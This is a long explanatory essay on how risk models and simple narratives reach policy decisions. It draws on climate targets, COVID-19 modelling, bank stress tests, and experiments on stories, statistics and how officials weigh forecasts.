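# Complex risk models and simple narratives in policy decisions: climate, pandemics, banking and AI

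## What risk models and narratives are, and how they reach a decision

A risk model is a set of explicit quantities and relations that an analyst uses to compute the likelihood or size of a harm. Governments commission such models for climate change, epidemics and bank failures, and researchers now build them for artificial intelligence (AI). Officials who receive the results often use a single number or a short story to explain their decisions, and sometimes to reach them. For example, *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* (2018), a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, states in its headline statements that global CO2 emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 in model pathways that hold warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. In the middle half of those pathways, the fall ranges from 40% to 60%. In February 2021 John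 Kerry, then the US climate envoy, gave a simpler public version, reported in CBS News' *John Kerry says Earth has 9 years to avert the worst consequences*. He said that scientists had stated three years earlier that "we had 12 years to avert the worst consequences of climate crisis", so nine were left.

Kerry dropped the range and the condition, and turned a cut in emissions into a deadline. The origin of the 12 years is disputed. In *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, Allen (2019), a lead author of the IPCC report, wrote that emissions fall to around half by 2030 in scenarios with a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C, which means acting at once rather than waiting 12 years. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the phrase to a different finding, extrapolated from observed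 warming, that at the current rate the world would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years after 2018. On that account, the slogan kept the low end of the range. Allen's best estimate for reaching 1.5 °C was around 2040. Kerry was still repeating the 12 years in 2024 (Michigan Public, *U.S. Climate Envoy John Kerry is giving up the job title*, 2024).

### What a risk model consists of

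A model represents a selected part of the world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls its target system. Its structure is the list of quantities it includes and the equations that link them. Its parameters are the fixed numbers in those equations, which modellers estimate from data or expert judgement. Its assumptions are what the modellers take as given, such as the speed of a vaccination programme. Its output is the computed harm, such as deaths, lost income or a bank's losses.

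A climate integrated assessment model links the economy to the climate. Population and economic growth determine energy use, energy use determines emissions, and emissions accumulate and warm the planet. Some models also feed the damage from warming back into the economy. DICE, built by the economist William Nordhaus, uses this damage to find the carbon price at which avoiding one more tonne of emissions costs as much as the harm that tonne would do. Many of the larger models start instead from a limit on warming and find the cheapest way to stay within it. *Scenarios* (2022), a book chapter on how the IPCC uses such work, counts about 30 integrated assessment models in the IPCC's fifth assessment and describes them as hard to communicate even among experts.

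The simplest epidemic model divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered groups. Each day βSI/N people move from susceptible to infected, where β reflects how often people meet and how easily the disease passes between them, and γI people move from infected to recovered. A case therefore lasts 1/γ days on average and, when everyone is susceptible, infects β/γ others. As people become immune, S falls, and each case infects an average of R = (β/γ) × (S/N) others. The epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. If β/γ is 3, the number of infected people starts to fall once less than a third of the population is still susceptible. Distancing lowers β, and a vaccine that blocks infection lowers S. Models used in practice split the population further by age and place, and can have hundreds of parameters.

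A bank stress test estimates how an imagined recession would affect a bank's accounts. The supervisor specifies a path for unemployment, house prices and interest rates, and models translate it into loan losses and income. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans and £12 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If the recession costs it £6 billion in bad loans while it earns £1 billion, its capital drops to £7 billion, or 7% of its original loans. The supervisor compares that figure with a minimum. Actual tests also weight each asset by risk, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan.

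The recession in a stress test is a scenario, which describes what would happen if stated assumptions held, with no claim that they will. A forecast describes what is likely to happen. Readers often mistake scenarios for forecasts. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an independent report on the UK's experience of COVID-19, distinguishes projections, which extended current trends by a few weeks, from scenarios, which ran for months and depended on guesses about vaccines, future policy and public behaviour. It reports that this difference was hard to explain to decision-makers, the press and the public.

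### Narrative, fidelity, legibility, trust and use

A narrative is a short causal account of what is happening, why, and what should be done, which people can retell without any calculation. "1.5 °C" is only a threshold, but "we have 12 years to avert the worst" is a narrative because it contains a danger and a demand, and listeners can fill in the cause. In *PM statement on coronavirus* (Johnson, 2020), the British prime minister told the public in March 2020 that the aim was to "delay and flatten the peak of the epidemic" by taking measures at the right time, which puts the logic of an epidemic model into one sentence. So a narrative need not oppose or distort a model. Models also contain narratives. The IPCC's current scenarios, for example, begin from written storylines about how societies might develop. In a footnote, the IPCC (2018) says that its headline statements, taken together,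 "provide a concise narrative".

Fidelity is how closely a model's structure and results match its target, the part of the world it describes. In *Validating Idealized Models*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg measures this match by dividing the total weight of the features that the model and target share by the total weight of the features that either one has. Each feature's weight depends on the model's purpose. A score of 1 means that the model and target share every relevant feature, and 0 means that they share none.

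A more detailed model is not necessarily a more faithful one. Weisberg compares two models of the old beech forests of central Europe. One is a flat grid in which each cell passes from open ground to birch to mixed wood to mature beech, and a falling tree exposes its neighbours to the sun. The other adds four height layers, tree crowns and storms. Both reproduce the patchiness of real forests. Ecologists judged the second an improvement, and only the second could show that storms synchronise growth among neighbouring patches. Weisberg still thinks it misleading to call the second model more accurate, because the flat model isn't meant to represent height. Whether the extra layers are worth including depends on the question the model is used to answer.

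Puy and Saltelli (2022), in *Mind the hubris*, point out that adding detail to a model can also add uncertainty, because every new parameter brings its own error and can interact with the others. With k parameters there are 2^k − k − 1 possible interactions: 4 for three parameters, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten. If each parameter can vary between 0 and 1, the possible combinations fill a cube of k dimensions. As parameters are added, most of that space soon lies in the corners, away from the central values. The corners take up 21% of the space with two parameters and 99.7% with ten. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) applies the same geometry to energy models. Exploring such a space takes many runs. Helgeson, Srikrishnan and colleagues (2019), in *Why simpler computer simulation models can be epistemically better for informing decisions*, argue that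 a simple, fast model can inform a decision better because modellers can run it often enough to learn how uncertain it is. The geometry only describes how far results could spread, and the actual spread depends on which interactions matter. A small model may also give a narrow range only because its builders left out processes they were uncertain about.

Legibility is how far a decision-maker can read a model's result, follow the reasoning behind it and see what it leaves out. It differs from simplicity, though many writers treat the two as the same. *Models and Managers* (Little, 1970), an influential paper on models for company managers, defines simple as "easy to understand". R is a single number, yet *Chapter 5* rates it as harder to interpret than counts of cases or hospital patients, because it averages over regions and groups and reflects transmission two to three weeks earlier. A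 large model can be made more legible by a plain interface that lets an official change one assumption and see what follows.

Trust is the weight a person gives a model's result when forming a belief, and use is the model's effect on the decision. A finance minister may believe a climate model and still reject the carbon tax it supports. Use also differs from citation. Johnson said in the same March 2020 speech that everything the government did was "based scrupulously on the best scientific advice". He was citing the advice, but to establish that it was used, one would have to know what the government would have done without it. A model can also be used without being cited. Little (2004), in *Comments on “Models and Managers”*, describes managers who relied on price sensitivities from statistical models, did not realise that a model was involved, and called the figures "data".

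### From the modeller to the decision

Few ministers ever see a model. In the UK during COVID-19, university groups ran their own models and brought the results to a committee called SPI-M-O, which agreed a consensus. From about May 2020, the committee statistically combined estimates of R from at least three models, and often more than ten. This is an example of an ensemble, a set of models of the same question whose results analysts compare or combine. The consensus informed the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose advice informed policy. A secretariat with experience of epidemiology and policy shaped the modellers' programme of work and interpreted the results for officials.

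Much of the simplifying in this chain happened before any politician was involved. According to *Chapter 5*, the consensus process emphasised qualitative lessons over the numbers, such as that earlier intervention works better than later. Officials also influenced the modelling by supplying some of the assumptions, including the speed of the vaccine rollout, and early on they asked modellers to predict the future. The public mostly learned of the results through the press and social media, which tended to pick out the most extreme ones.

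The climate chain is longer. Research groups produce scenarios, IPCC authors assess them, governments approve a summary for policymakers, and negotiators and their advisers draw on the summary. Allen recalls spending several days explaining to government delegates what the authors could and could not say about how close the world was to 1.5 °C. Careful wording at that stage can still be changed later. In November 2021, a draft decision at the COP26 climate summit tied a 45% cut in CO2 by 2030 to limiting warming to 1.5 °C "by 2100". Allen (2021) objected in *“1.5 °C by 2100” in the draft decision text* and was also concerned to hear that delegates had been told the IPCC report supported the sentence. The IPCC's headline statement gave the 45% figure for pathways with little or no overshoot and did not mention 2100.

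Like politicians, researchers sometimes drop conditions. *Scenarios* observes that the assumptions and limitations of scenarios are often lost when the scenarios are passed on. For example, the IPCC advised researchers to use the full range of its 1992 scenarios, but many took a single high-emission one as their baseline. A bank stress test passes through fewer hands, because the supervisor that commissions the calculation often also sets the bank's capital.

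### The case for simplifying

If so much detail disappears on the way to a decision, modellers might do better to leave it out from the start and control what remains. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A risk model does good only by changing decisions.
2. Decision-makers give little weight to models they cannot follow, and go by simple narratives instead.
3. They would give more weight to a simpler model, or to a simpler presentation of the same model.
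4. The accuracy lost by simplifying costs less than the added use gains.

Modellers should therefore give up detail in order to be understood.

Little made an early version of this case. His 1970 paper began by complaining that managers "practically never" used the models that management scientists built for them. In 2004, he explained that managers rejected black boxes and fell back on very simple mental models, often considering one variable at a time. He proposed a model that is simple, robust, easy to control, adaptive and easy to communicate with. He also wanted it to be complete on the important issues, which limits how much it can be simplified.

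The first premise is the least disputed, though a model may also help by showing analysts which data to collect, well before any decision. The second and third are claims about how people behave, and one could be true without the other, because an official who ignores a complicated model may ignore a simple one too. Little himself reports an exception to the second. His colleague Marshall Fisher had found that managers closely involved in a decision refused recommendations they did not understand, but that black boxes could run routine tasks, such as overnight delivery scheduling, after a period of validation. Little concluded that complex models can win trust if their builders show often enough that they work.

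The third premise doesn't distinguish between a simpler presentation, which leaves the detailed model intact, and a simpler model, which replaces it. *Modelling complex systems of heterogeneous agents to better design sustainability transitions policy* (2015) accepts that complex models are harder to use in policy circles but argues that their realism outweighs the difficulty. On this view, communication between scientists and officials is what needs to improve. As a warning, the paper cites DICE, a model that Nordhaus designed for illustration, with sketchy data, and that governments including those of the US and the UK later used for policy.

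The fourth premise compares models by multiplying each one's chance of changing a decision by the value of its advice when followed. Suppose a detailed model has a one-in-ten chance of changing a decision and a simple one has three in ten. The simple model does more good on average if its advice is worth more than a third as much. If the simplification leads to the wrong policy, the advice has negative value and wider use increases the harm. More use also does not guarantee better decisions. Little cites two field experiments and one laboratory study in which people decided better with the help of a model that rested partly on judgement, and another set of laboratory experiments in which they decided worse on average.

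Each premise needs its own test. Research on how people weigh stories against statistics is relevant to the second premise, and experiments with policymakers are relevant to the second and third. The fourth depends on how well simple measures have predicted harm compared with detailed ones, and on what governments did with the models they had.

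## Why stories can outweigh statistics

The second premise of the case for simplifying is that decision-makers rely on simple narratives when they cannot follow a model. Whether they do depends partly on psychology. If people give more weight to a story than to a number with the same content, modellers who report numbers are at a disadvantage, however clear the numbers are. Recent experiments suggest that stories do carry more weight, but mainly after a delay, because people forget numbers faster.

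### Experiments with stories and statistics

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2022), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann told participants about three hypothetical products, each with positive and negative reviews, and asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen review was positive. With no further information, the right answer was 50%. For one product, participants then read a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read about a single review, with six or seven sentences on the reviewer's experience. In one, a man called Justin gets stale fish and a rude waiter. For the third, they learned nothing more. The researchers rewarded accurate estimates and asked for the estimates again a day later, as they had told participants they would. Of the 1,500 people who completed the first survey on Prolific, an online research platform, 985 remained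 in the final sample.

At first, the statistic moved estimates by an average of 20.6 percentage points and the story by 18.3, close to the 22.0 and 18.7 that a careful calculation from the numbers alone would give. A day later, the effect of the statistic had fallen to 5.6 points and that of the story to 12.3, so a single review counted for more than twice as much as a sample of reviews. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports declines of 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

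Most of the difference came from forgetting. When the researchers asked participants what they remembered about each product, 61% correctly recalled that they had read a story and whether it was favourable, compared with 27% for statistics. Only 7% could give the exact numbers. Among participants who remembered what they had read, stories and statistics kept their effect almost equally well. Graeber and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference: people mix up review figures because they resemble one another, while the stale fish belongs to only one product. The gap between stories and statistics grew as the researchers raised the number of products from one to three, then six. Asking participants to imagine a typical review while reading a statistic did not change its effect at first, but made that effect last longer.

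However, the story and the statistic differed in content, because the statistic covered many reviews and the story covered only one, with details that a reader could reasonably take as evidence about the rest. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) comes closer to an equal comparison. Its 1,500 participants, also from Prolific, judged four hypothetical companies. They saw one analyst's recommendation for each company, and two of the four recommendations came with a short story that pointed in the same direction. The researchers then revealed that half of the recommendations had been about a different company, so participants should have returned to their starting estimates for those companies. Instead, their estimates remained about 1 percentage point away from the starting estimate after a recommendation alone, and 4.2 points away after a recommendation with a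 story. They were also more confident in the estimates they had formed from false stories.

This effect is small, and it disappeared when Musolff and colleagues used more neutral stories instead of clearly favourable or unfavourable ones. In the memory experiment, by contrast, 49% of participants correctly recalled even a neutral story, far more than recalled a statistic. Stories do not always have an advantage, however. Ecker et al. (2020), who varied how long they waited before testing, found that narrative corrections were no better than other corrections at getting people to give up misinformation.

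People remember stories better than numbers and find some stories harder to discard, but when they first read them, they believe both about as readily. This finding is too narrow to establish the second premise. The experiments also mostly tested anecdotes rather than narratives, which are causal accounts. Musolff and colleagues likewise treat a story as a piece of data and a narrative as something that organises how people interpret data. Economists have proposed two formal theories of how people choose between narratives.

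### Choosing the account that fits the past

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) assume that people adopt whichever interpretation makes the known data most probable. An interpretation states how likely the data would be under each possible condition of the world. A listener measures its fit by averaging these likelihoods, weighting each condition by how probable it seemed beforehand. After adopting the interpretation with the best fit, the listener updates their beliefs as would be correct if it were true.

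Suppose a country has had five quiet years without any bank failures, and a minister thinks the banking system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. One adviser argues that the risk is low, because the chance of a failure is 2% a year in a safe system and 30% a year in a dangerous one. Five quiet years then have a probability of 0.98⁵, or 90%, if the system is safe and 0.7⁵, or 17%, if it is dangerous. A second adviser argues that the risk is building, because small failures are normal in a safe system and keep bankers careful. On this account, a safe system would go five years without a failure only 30% of the time, while a dangerous system is always quiet until it breaks.

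| Interpretation of the five quiet years | Their probability if the system is safe | Their probability if it is dangerous | Fit | Resulting belief that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is low | 90% | 17% | 54% | 16% |
| The risk is building | 30% | 100% | 65% | 77% |
| Quiet years prove nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Each account's fit is the average of its two probabilities, because the minister began with equal odds. The minister's final belief in danger is the probability under danger divided by the sum of the two, so for the second adviser it is 100/(30 + 100), or 77%. A minister who hears both advisers chooses the second, whose account fits better, and ends up fairly sure of danger. The minister never checks whether safe systems really have small failures, an assumption the second adviser was free to choose after seeing the data.

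The third row shows that an interpretation under which the data were certain to occur fits perfectly but changes nobody's mind. A better fit leaves less room for persuasion, because the final belief cannot exceed the initial belief divided by the fit. A rival needs a fit of at least 54% to beat the first adviser, so the rival can raise the minister's belief in danger to at most 0.5/0.54, or about 93%. If the first adviser's account had a fit of 90%, the limit would be 56%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that someone who has heard the true interpretation is easiest to mislead when that interpretation fits the data poorly.

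This could be a problem for honest risk models. A modeller who estimates risks in advance has to spread probability over many possible outcomes, so the model will give only a modest probability to whatever happens, whereas someone who writes a story afterwards can fit it to the events exactly. Competition between persuaders does not necessarily help. In an earlier version of the paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) find that rival persuaders tend to "neutralize the data", because each has to offer a better fit than the last. In the example, the minister would end up in the third row, having learned nothing from five years of evidence.

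### Choosing the account that offers hope

Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, represent a narrative as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. People estimate the strength of each arrow from accurate long-run data. They reach wrong conclusions when the diagram leaves out a variable or puts one in the wrong place. *Narratives in economics* (2021) describes one of their examples, in which trade policy affects imports from China and imports affect American employment.

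True data can support a false conclusion. Suppose, for example, that tariffs have no effect on employment. Industry is weak in half of all years, and employment is low in exactly those years. The government imposes tariffs in half of all years, regardless of the state of industry. Imports are high only when industry is weak and there is no tariff. Weak industry causes both high imports and low employment, but in the narrative, high imports cause low employment.

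In the data, employment is never high when imports are high, and it is high in two-thirds of the years when imports are low. With a tariff, imports are always low, so a believer in the narrative puts the probability of high employment at two-thirds. Without a tariff, imports are low only half the time, so the believer puts it at one-third. The tariff therefore appears to double the chance of high employment, but the true chance is one-half with or without it.

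Eliaz and Spiegler assume that people choose the combination of narrative and policy that implies the best future, whether or not it is accurate. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) illustrates the consequences with two narratives about masks, one in which masks reduce infections and one in which they make no difference. While most people wear masks, cases are low, and the narrative that masks make no difference is attractive because it implies that people can stop wearing them and cases will stay low. Once people stop, cases rise, and the narrative that masks work becomes attractive because it implies that a small inconvenience will bring cases down. Each narrative becomes more attractive when the other is popular, so neither can remain the only one people believe, even if it is true.

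Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial provide some evidence for this mechanism in *Competing Narratives in Action*. They studied which narratives people adopted about a new health risk, and could explain the pattern with a model in which people partly believe what they want to believe. They conclude that adopting a wrong narrative raises infection rates.

The two theories can make opposite predictions. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2022) notes that in one, people choose narratives by how well they account for past observations, while in the other they choose by what they are motivated to believe. A minister who judges by fit would accept a well-supported warning that risk is building. A minister drawn to hope would prefer to hear that the risk is low, unless the warning came with an affordable remedy. Kerry's "12 years to avert the worst" is a warning of this kind, because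 it is alarming but also implies that action will work.

In these two theories, a narrative succeeds because it fits the past better or leads people to expect better results, not because it is simple. Simplicity may also help, since neither theory includes the effort of understanding a model. But if the theories are even partly right, a modeller who only removes detail does not address the main attractions of the competing story.

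### When nobody knows the probabilities

Narratives lead people astray in both of these theories, but conviction narrative theory is more favourable to them. In standard decision theory, a burglar who sees a 20% chance of being caught, and who values capture at −8 and success at +3, calculates an expected value of 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = 0.8 and goes ahead. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2023) argues that many important decisions do not allow such a calculation. When a virus mutates and people react to policies in unforeseen ways, for example, nobody can list the possible outcomes or give each a probability. The theory is about decisions under this "radical uncertainty".

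A person first looks for the narrative that best explains the situation, relying on rules of thumb and on what feels right. For example, a government might decide that a new virus is more like flu or more like plague. The person then uses the narrative to imagine what an action would lead to, picturing one future at a time instead of averaging over several. Their emotional response to that future moves them to take the action or avoid it, and later helps them stick to the decision. People also share parts of narratives, which lets them draw on what others have learned. Johnson and colleagues consider this a reasonable but fallible way to decide.

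In studies by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, participants gave verdicts on realistic trial evidence, and most justified their verdicts with causal stories. When the researchers scrambled the order of the evidence, which made it harder to build a coherent story, the verdicts changed dramatically. This supports the theory that people use stories to decide, but it is weaker support for the claim that doing so is reasonable, because the order of the evidence should not determine whether a defendant is guilty.

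The journal published the theory together with 27 commentaries. In one of them, the philosopher Daniel Greco accused Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett of a double standard. They reject probabilities because nobody can list every possible outcome, he argued, but nobody can list every possible narrative either. If people may use rules of thumb to reduce the narratives to a few, they may do the same with outcomes and then assign rough probabilities to those few. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett accept this in principle in their reply, *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought* (2022). They also concede that they have no detailed account of how people come up with narratives, and suggest that people take most of them from their social surroundings.

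Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, argued that probabilities can represent even radical uncertainty, because knowing that something is unpredictable is information a model can include. Johnson and colleagues reply that this works for stable processes such as vision, but that in an economy the process itself can change. They add that people can judge one event more likely than another without having a probability for either, just as someone can see that one bag holds more black marbles than another without counting them.

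Another critique, *High-stakes decisions do not require narrative conviction but narrative flexibility* (2023), argues that people keep several possibilities in mind throughout a decision, rather than settling on one narrative, and benefit from doing so. Johnson and colleagues replied that people may consider several futures in turn, but adopt one provisionally and cannot weigh them all together. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, accepted radical uncertainty but asked whether any general theory of decisions under it is possible. Johnson and colleagues answered that their theory can explain how people decide, but cannot predict or prescribe their choices.

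That answer leaves little support for the idea that officials should prefer a narrative to rough probabilities. The authors also raise a difficulty that none of their critics had mentioned. The narratives a society passes on do not necessarily help people decide well, since a narrative can also spread because it signals loyalty to a group. Feedback from outcomes can correct a bad narrative about a frequent problem, but rare disasters provide little feedback. The case for trusting inherited narratives is therefore weakest where probabilities are hardest to estimate.

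### How a narrative can relate to a model

Whether it matters that a story outweighs a statistic depends on whether the story summarises a risk model, contradicts one, or fills a gap where none exists.

A narrative summarises a model if people who act on the narrative do what the model supports. The British aim of flattening the peak summarised an epidemic model in this way. An official who follows such a narrative is using the model. The memory experiments suggest that the narrative may even help, since participants remembered a statistic better when they attached an imagined review to it. Some climate researchers build stories from model results for similar reasons. But a narrative can contradict the model if it leaves out the model's conditions, as when people take "12 years" to mean that they can wait.

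Relying on a narrative is most worrying when it and a model support different actions, because an official who follows the narrative then loses whatever the model had to offer. Sometimes that is no loss. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used value-at-risk models, which estimate a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely. Johnson and colleagues call the models' probability assumptions disastrous because they ignored the possibility of events that had never occurred. A banker who worried about a story of house prices falling everywhere at once would probably have done better than one who trusted the calculation. The reply also warns that policymakers may treat an economic model as literally true and apply it to situations it does not fit.

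A narrative takes the place of a model when nobody has modelled the question, or when the existing models leave out the process that matters. Early in an epidemic, when little is known about how the disease spreads, a comparison with flu may be all that officials have. Building a rough model might help in this case, but simplifying cannot, because there is no model to simplify.

People can also claim that a risk cannot be estimated when it can. In another commentary, Igor Grossmann, Ethan Meyers and Richard Eibach point out that radical uncertainty may itself be a narrative. Some vaccine sceptics argued that nobody could know whether COVID-19 vaccination was in their interest until long-term data arrived, although clinical evidence already showed that the vaccines worked. Ben Newell and Aba Szollosi asked how people can recognise that probabilities do not apply, and the reply leaves this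 question largely unanswered. Before relying on a narrative because the probabilities seem unknowable, an official therefore has reason to ask whether anyone has tried to estimate them.

### From the public to officials

Experiments on officials would test the second premise most directly, but nearly all of the evidence above comes from the general public. Graeber and colleagues and Musolff and colleagues both recruited people online to judge invented products or companies. Officials keep notes and can reread a briefing before a meeting, whereas Graeber and colleagues excluded participants who reported writing the information down, so their result applies to people who rely on memory. But officials also deal with many subjects at once, and the advantage of stories grew with the number of products. This advantage is therefore most likely to affect a minister who recalls a briefing days later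 without the papers.

Specialists also think in narratives, but in more detailed ones. During the recent surge in inflation, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 US households and 100 academic experts to explain the economy in their own words, and drew the explanations as causal diagrams. The households' accounts were less detailed than the experts', focused more on supply than on demand, and were often politically charged. Officials who have worked in a field for years may reason more like the experts, and a newly appointed minister more like the households.

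Advisers also influence whether officials receive a story or a number, so an official who relies on a story may never have been given a number. Musolff and colleagues cite research by Thaler and colleagues in which experts were much more likely to use words instead of numbers when they wanted to persuade than when they wanted to inform.

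## Do policymakers change their minds when shown model results?

The second and third premises of the case for simplifying are that decision-makers give little weight to models they cannot follow, and that they would give more weight to something simpler. Researchers have tested parts of both on climate negotiators, mayors and civil servants. Most of these officials shifted their views towards the evidence they saw, but few accepted it fully. Simplifying sometimes helped, but at the Paris climate conference the most detailed chart was the most persuasive.

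### Climate forecasts at the Paris conference

*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. The paper describes more than half of them as negotiators, including eight heads of delegation, but its table of participants lists only 104 negotiators. Each participant first estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would be below 2 °C, 2–3 °C, 3–4 °C or above 4 °C if countries carried out the emissions pledges they had made for the conference. Participants considered 2–3 °C the most likely, closely followed by 3–4 °C. Their median probability for staying below 2 °C was 8%. The conference went on to adopt the goal of keeping warming "well below" 2 °C.

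The researchers then showed participants one possible path for global emissions, roughly constant after 2030, and the warming that 30 climate models implied for it. They told participants to take the emissions path as given and asked for the four probabilities again. Each participant saw one of three charts, chosen at random. The simplest showed a box covering the middle 90% of the models' estimates, with a line at the mean. Another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the most detailed had a dot for every model.

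About 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four probabilities. Bosetti and colleagues measured how far people moved by treating each set of four probabilities as a point in space and calculating the distances between points. On this scale, two people who are certain of different temperature ranges are 1.41 apart. On average, the policymakers' first answers were 0.41 from the forecast and their revised answers were 0.32 from it, so they closed about a fifth of the gap. Their revised answers were only 0.21 from their first ones. These figures are rough because only 18% of participants gave initial probabilities that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the rest.

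For any one temperature range, policymakers who saw a dot for every model were roughly 16 percentage points more likely to move closer to the forecast than those who saw only the box. Adding dots only for the outlying models made no difference. The evidence for the detailed chart is not strong, however, because the chart had no advantage for warming above 4 °C and its effect was not statistically significant when the researchers measured distance from the forecast across all four ranges.

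In May 2016, the researchers repeated the main part of the experiment with MBA students from seven European business schools (140 students according to the main text, 113 according to the methods section), who had spent months preparing to play national delegates in a simulated negotiation. The students began with beliefs similar to the policymakers', but 25% adopted the forecast almost exactly, and as a group they ended up closer to it than the policymakers did. The type of chart made no significant difference to the students. If the researchers had tested their charts only on students, as is common, they would have concluded that the choice of chart didn't matter.

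### How much weight a forecast deserves

Researchers who study advice often measure how far a person moves towards it as a fraction of the distance they could have moved. This fraction is the weight on advice:

w = (revised belief − prior) / (forecast − prior)

The prior is what the person believed before seeing the forecast. Suppose an official thinks a town has a 10% chance of flooding this year, sees a model's forecast of 30%, and revises the estimate to 16%. The weight given to the forecast is (16 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the official ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 means the official adopted it. The weight is negative if the official moves away from the forecast, and above 1 if the official overshoots it. The weight measures how much the official trusted the forecast, but does not show whether that trust was justified.

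Giving a model's forecast a low weight can be reasonable. If the official's prior estimate and the forecast have independent, normally distributed errors, the best weight on the forecast is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of the two variances. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) uses this benchmark. Suppose an official expects 2.5 °C of warming with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and a model gives 3 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The best weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so the official should move only to 2.6 °C. If the two estimates were equally uncertain, the best weight would be 0.5.

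Officials who already know the forecast should also give it little further weight, because otherwise they would count the same evidence twice. This may explain some of the caution in Paris, where the policymakers' initial beliefs resembled estimates of 2.7 °C and 3.5 °C that were circulating before the conference. But the second question was about one emissions path, and participants without special knowledge of climate models had little reason to prefer their own guess to the results of 30 models. In a preprint, Bosetti and colleagues called adopting the forecast "the rational thing to do" for such people. In the later version, they wrote only that such people could adopt it, and added that those who knew of controversies over the forecast could reasonably rely more on their own views.

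They suggest several reasons why policymakers moved less than students. One is that policymakers were more confident in their first answers, with a median confidence of 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4 for the students. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the more confident ones stayed further from the forecast. Negotiators stayed further away than the other policymakers, but confidence made no such difference among them. They may instead have been reluctant to give an answer that differed from their country's position.

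The preprint also raises the possibility that participants considered how likely the emissions path was, although the researchers had told them to take it as given. People who negotiate over emissions would find this harder to avoid than students would. A negotiator who trusted the climate models completely but expected emissions to fall after 2030 would give a lower estimate of warming, and so would appear to distrust the models.

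The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but none of them is that the model was hard to follow, which is the reason the second premise gives. A simpler model would not free a negotiator from a national position, and would probably do little to reduce overconfidence. If participants answered the wrong question, the researchers needed to phrase it more clearly, and the low weight is poor evidence of distrust.

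### The weight officials give to research findings

Experiments with research findings give a better measure of how much weight policymakers give to evidence, because participants usually answer the same question before and after seeing the findings. In Brazil, Hjort and colleagues recruited 764 officials from 579 municipalities, almost half of them mayors. The officials predicted how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. Each then had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could offer some of them to learn the result of a study done elsewhere. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth about $36, so they put some value on evidence. Most received the result for free, whatever they had offered.

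Officials gave the first study an average weight of 0.37. The weight fell by 30% for a second study, as one would expect if they had learned from the first. Individuals differed widely, with 28% not changing their answers, 15% moving in the wrong direction and 13% overshooting. Rounding probably explains some of this variation, since officials could only answer in steps of 0.1 standard deviations.

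The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was smaller than the sample sizes justified. If two studies differ only in size, the variance of each result is inversely proportional to its sample size. The ratio of the weight on the study to the weight on the official's prior belief, w/(1 − w), should therefore be proportional to sample size. A study in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, but the ratio was only 1.8 times as high. Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether officials gave the large study too little weight or the small one too much.

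Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied this neglect of uncertainty in more detail. They surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and by video call. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, then saw invented results that were better or worse than they had expected. Some results came with a narrow confidence interval, some with a wide one and some with none.

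Participants gave about 0.17 more weight to good news than to bad, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers kept only weights between 0 and 1. The evidence that participants neglected the width of the interval is also mixed, because the effect was significant in only one of three regressions. Vivalt and Coville used their estimates of both biases to calculate what a typical participant would believe after reading six studies. The participant would expect an effect 9% larger than a correct calculation implies, and would give a range of 2.2 percentage points instead of the correct 3.2.

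The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's sample began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups learned from new results. They had only about 84 policymakers, so they could easily have missed a difference, but their results don't suggest that policymakers handle evidence much worse than researchers do.

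A more recent experiment found that officials paid very little attention to the quality of evidence. For *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed 1,713 US local government employees pairs of invented programmes in November 2025 and asked which, if either, they would recommend. A table listed each programme's randomly varied features, including its cost, its effect and how researchers had evaluated it.

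| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | +8.9 |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 (not statistically significant) |

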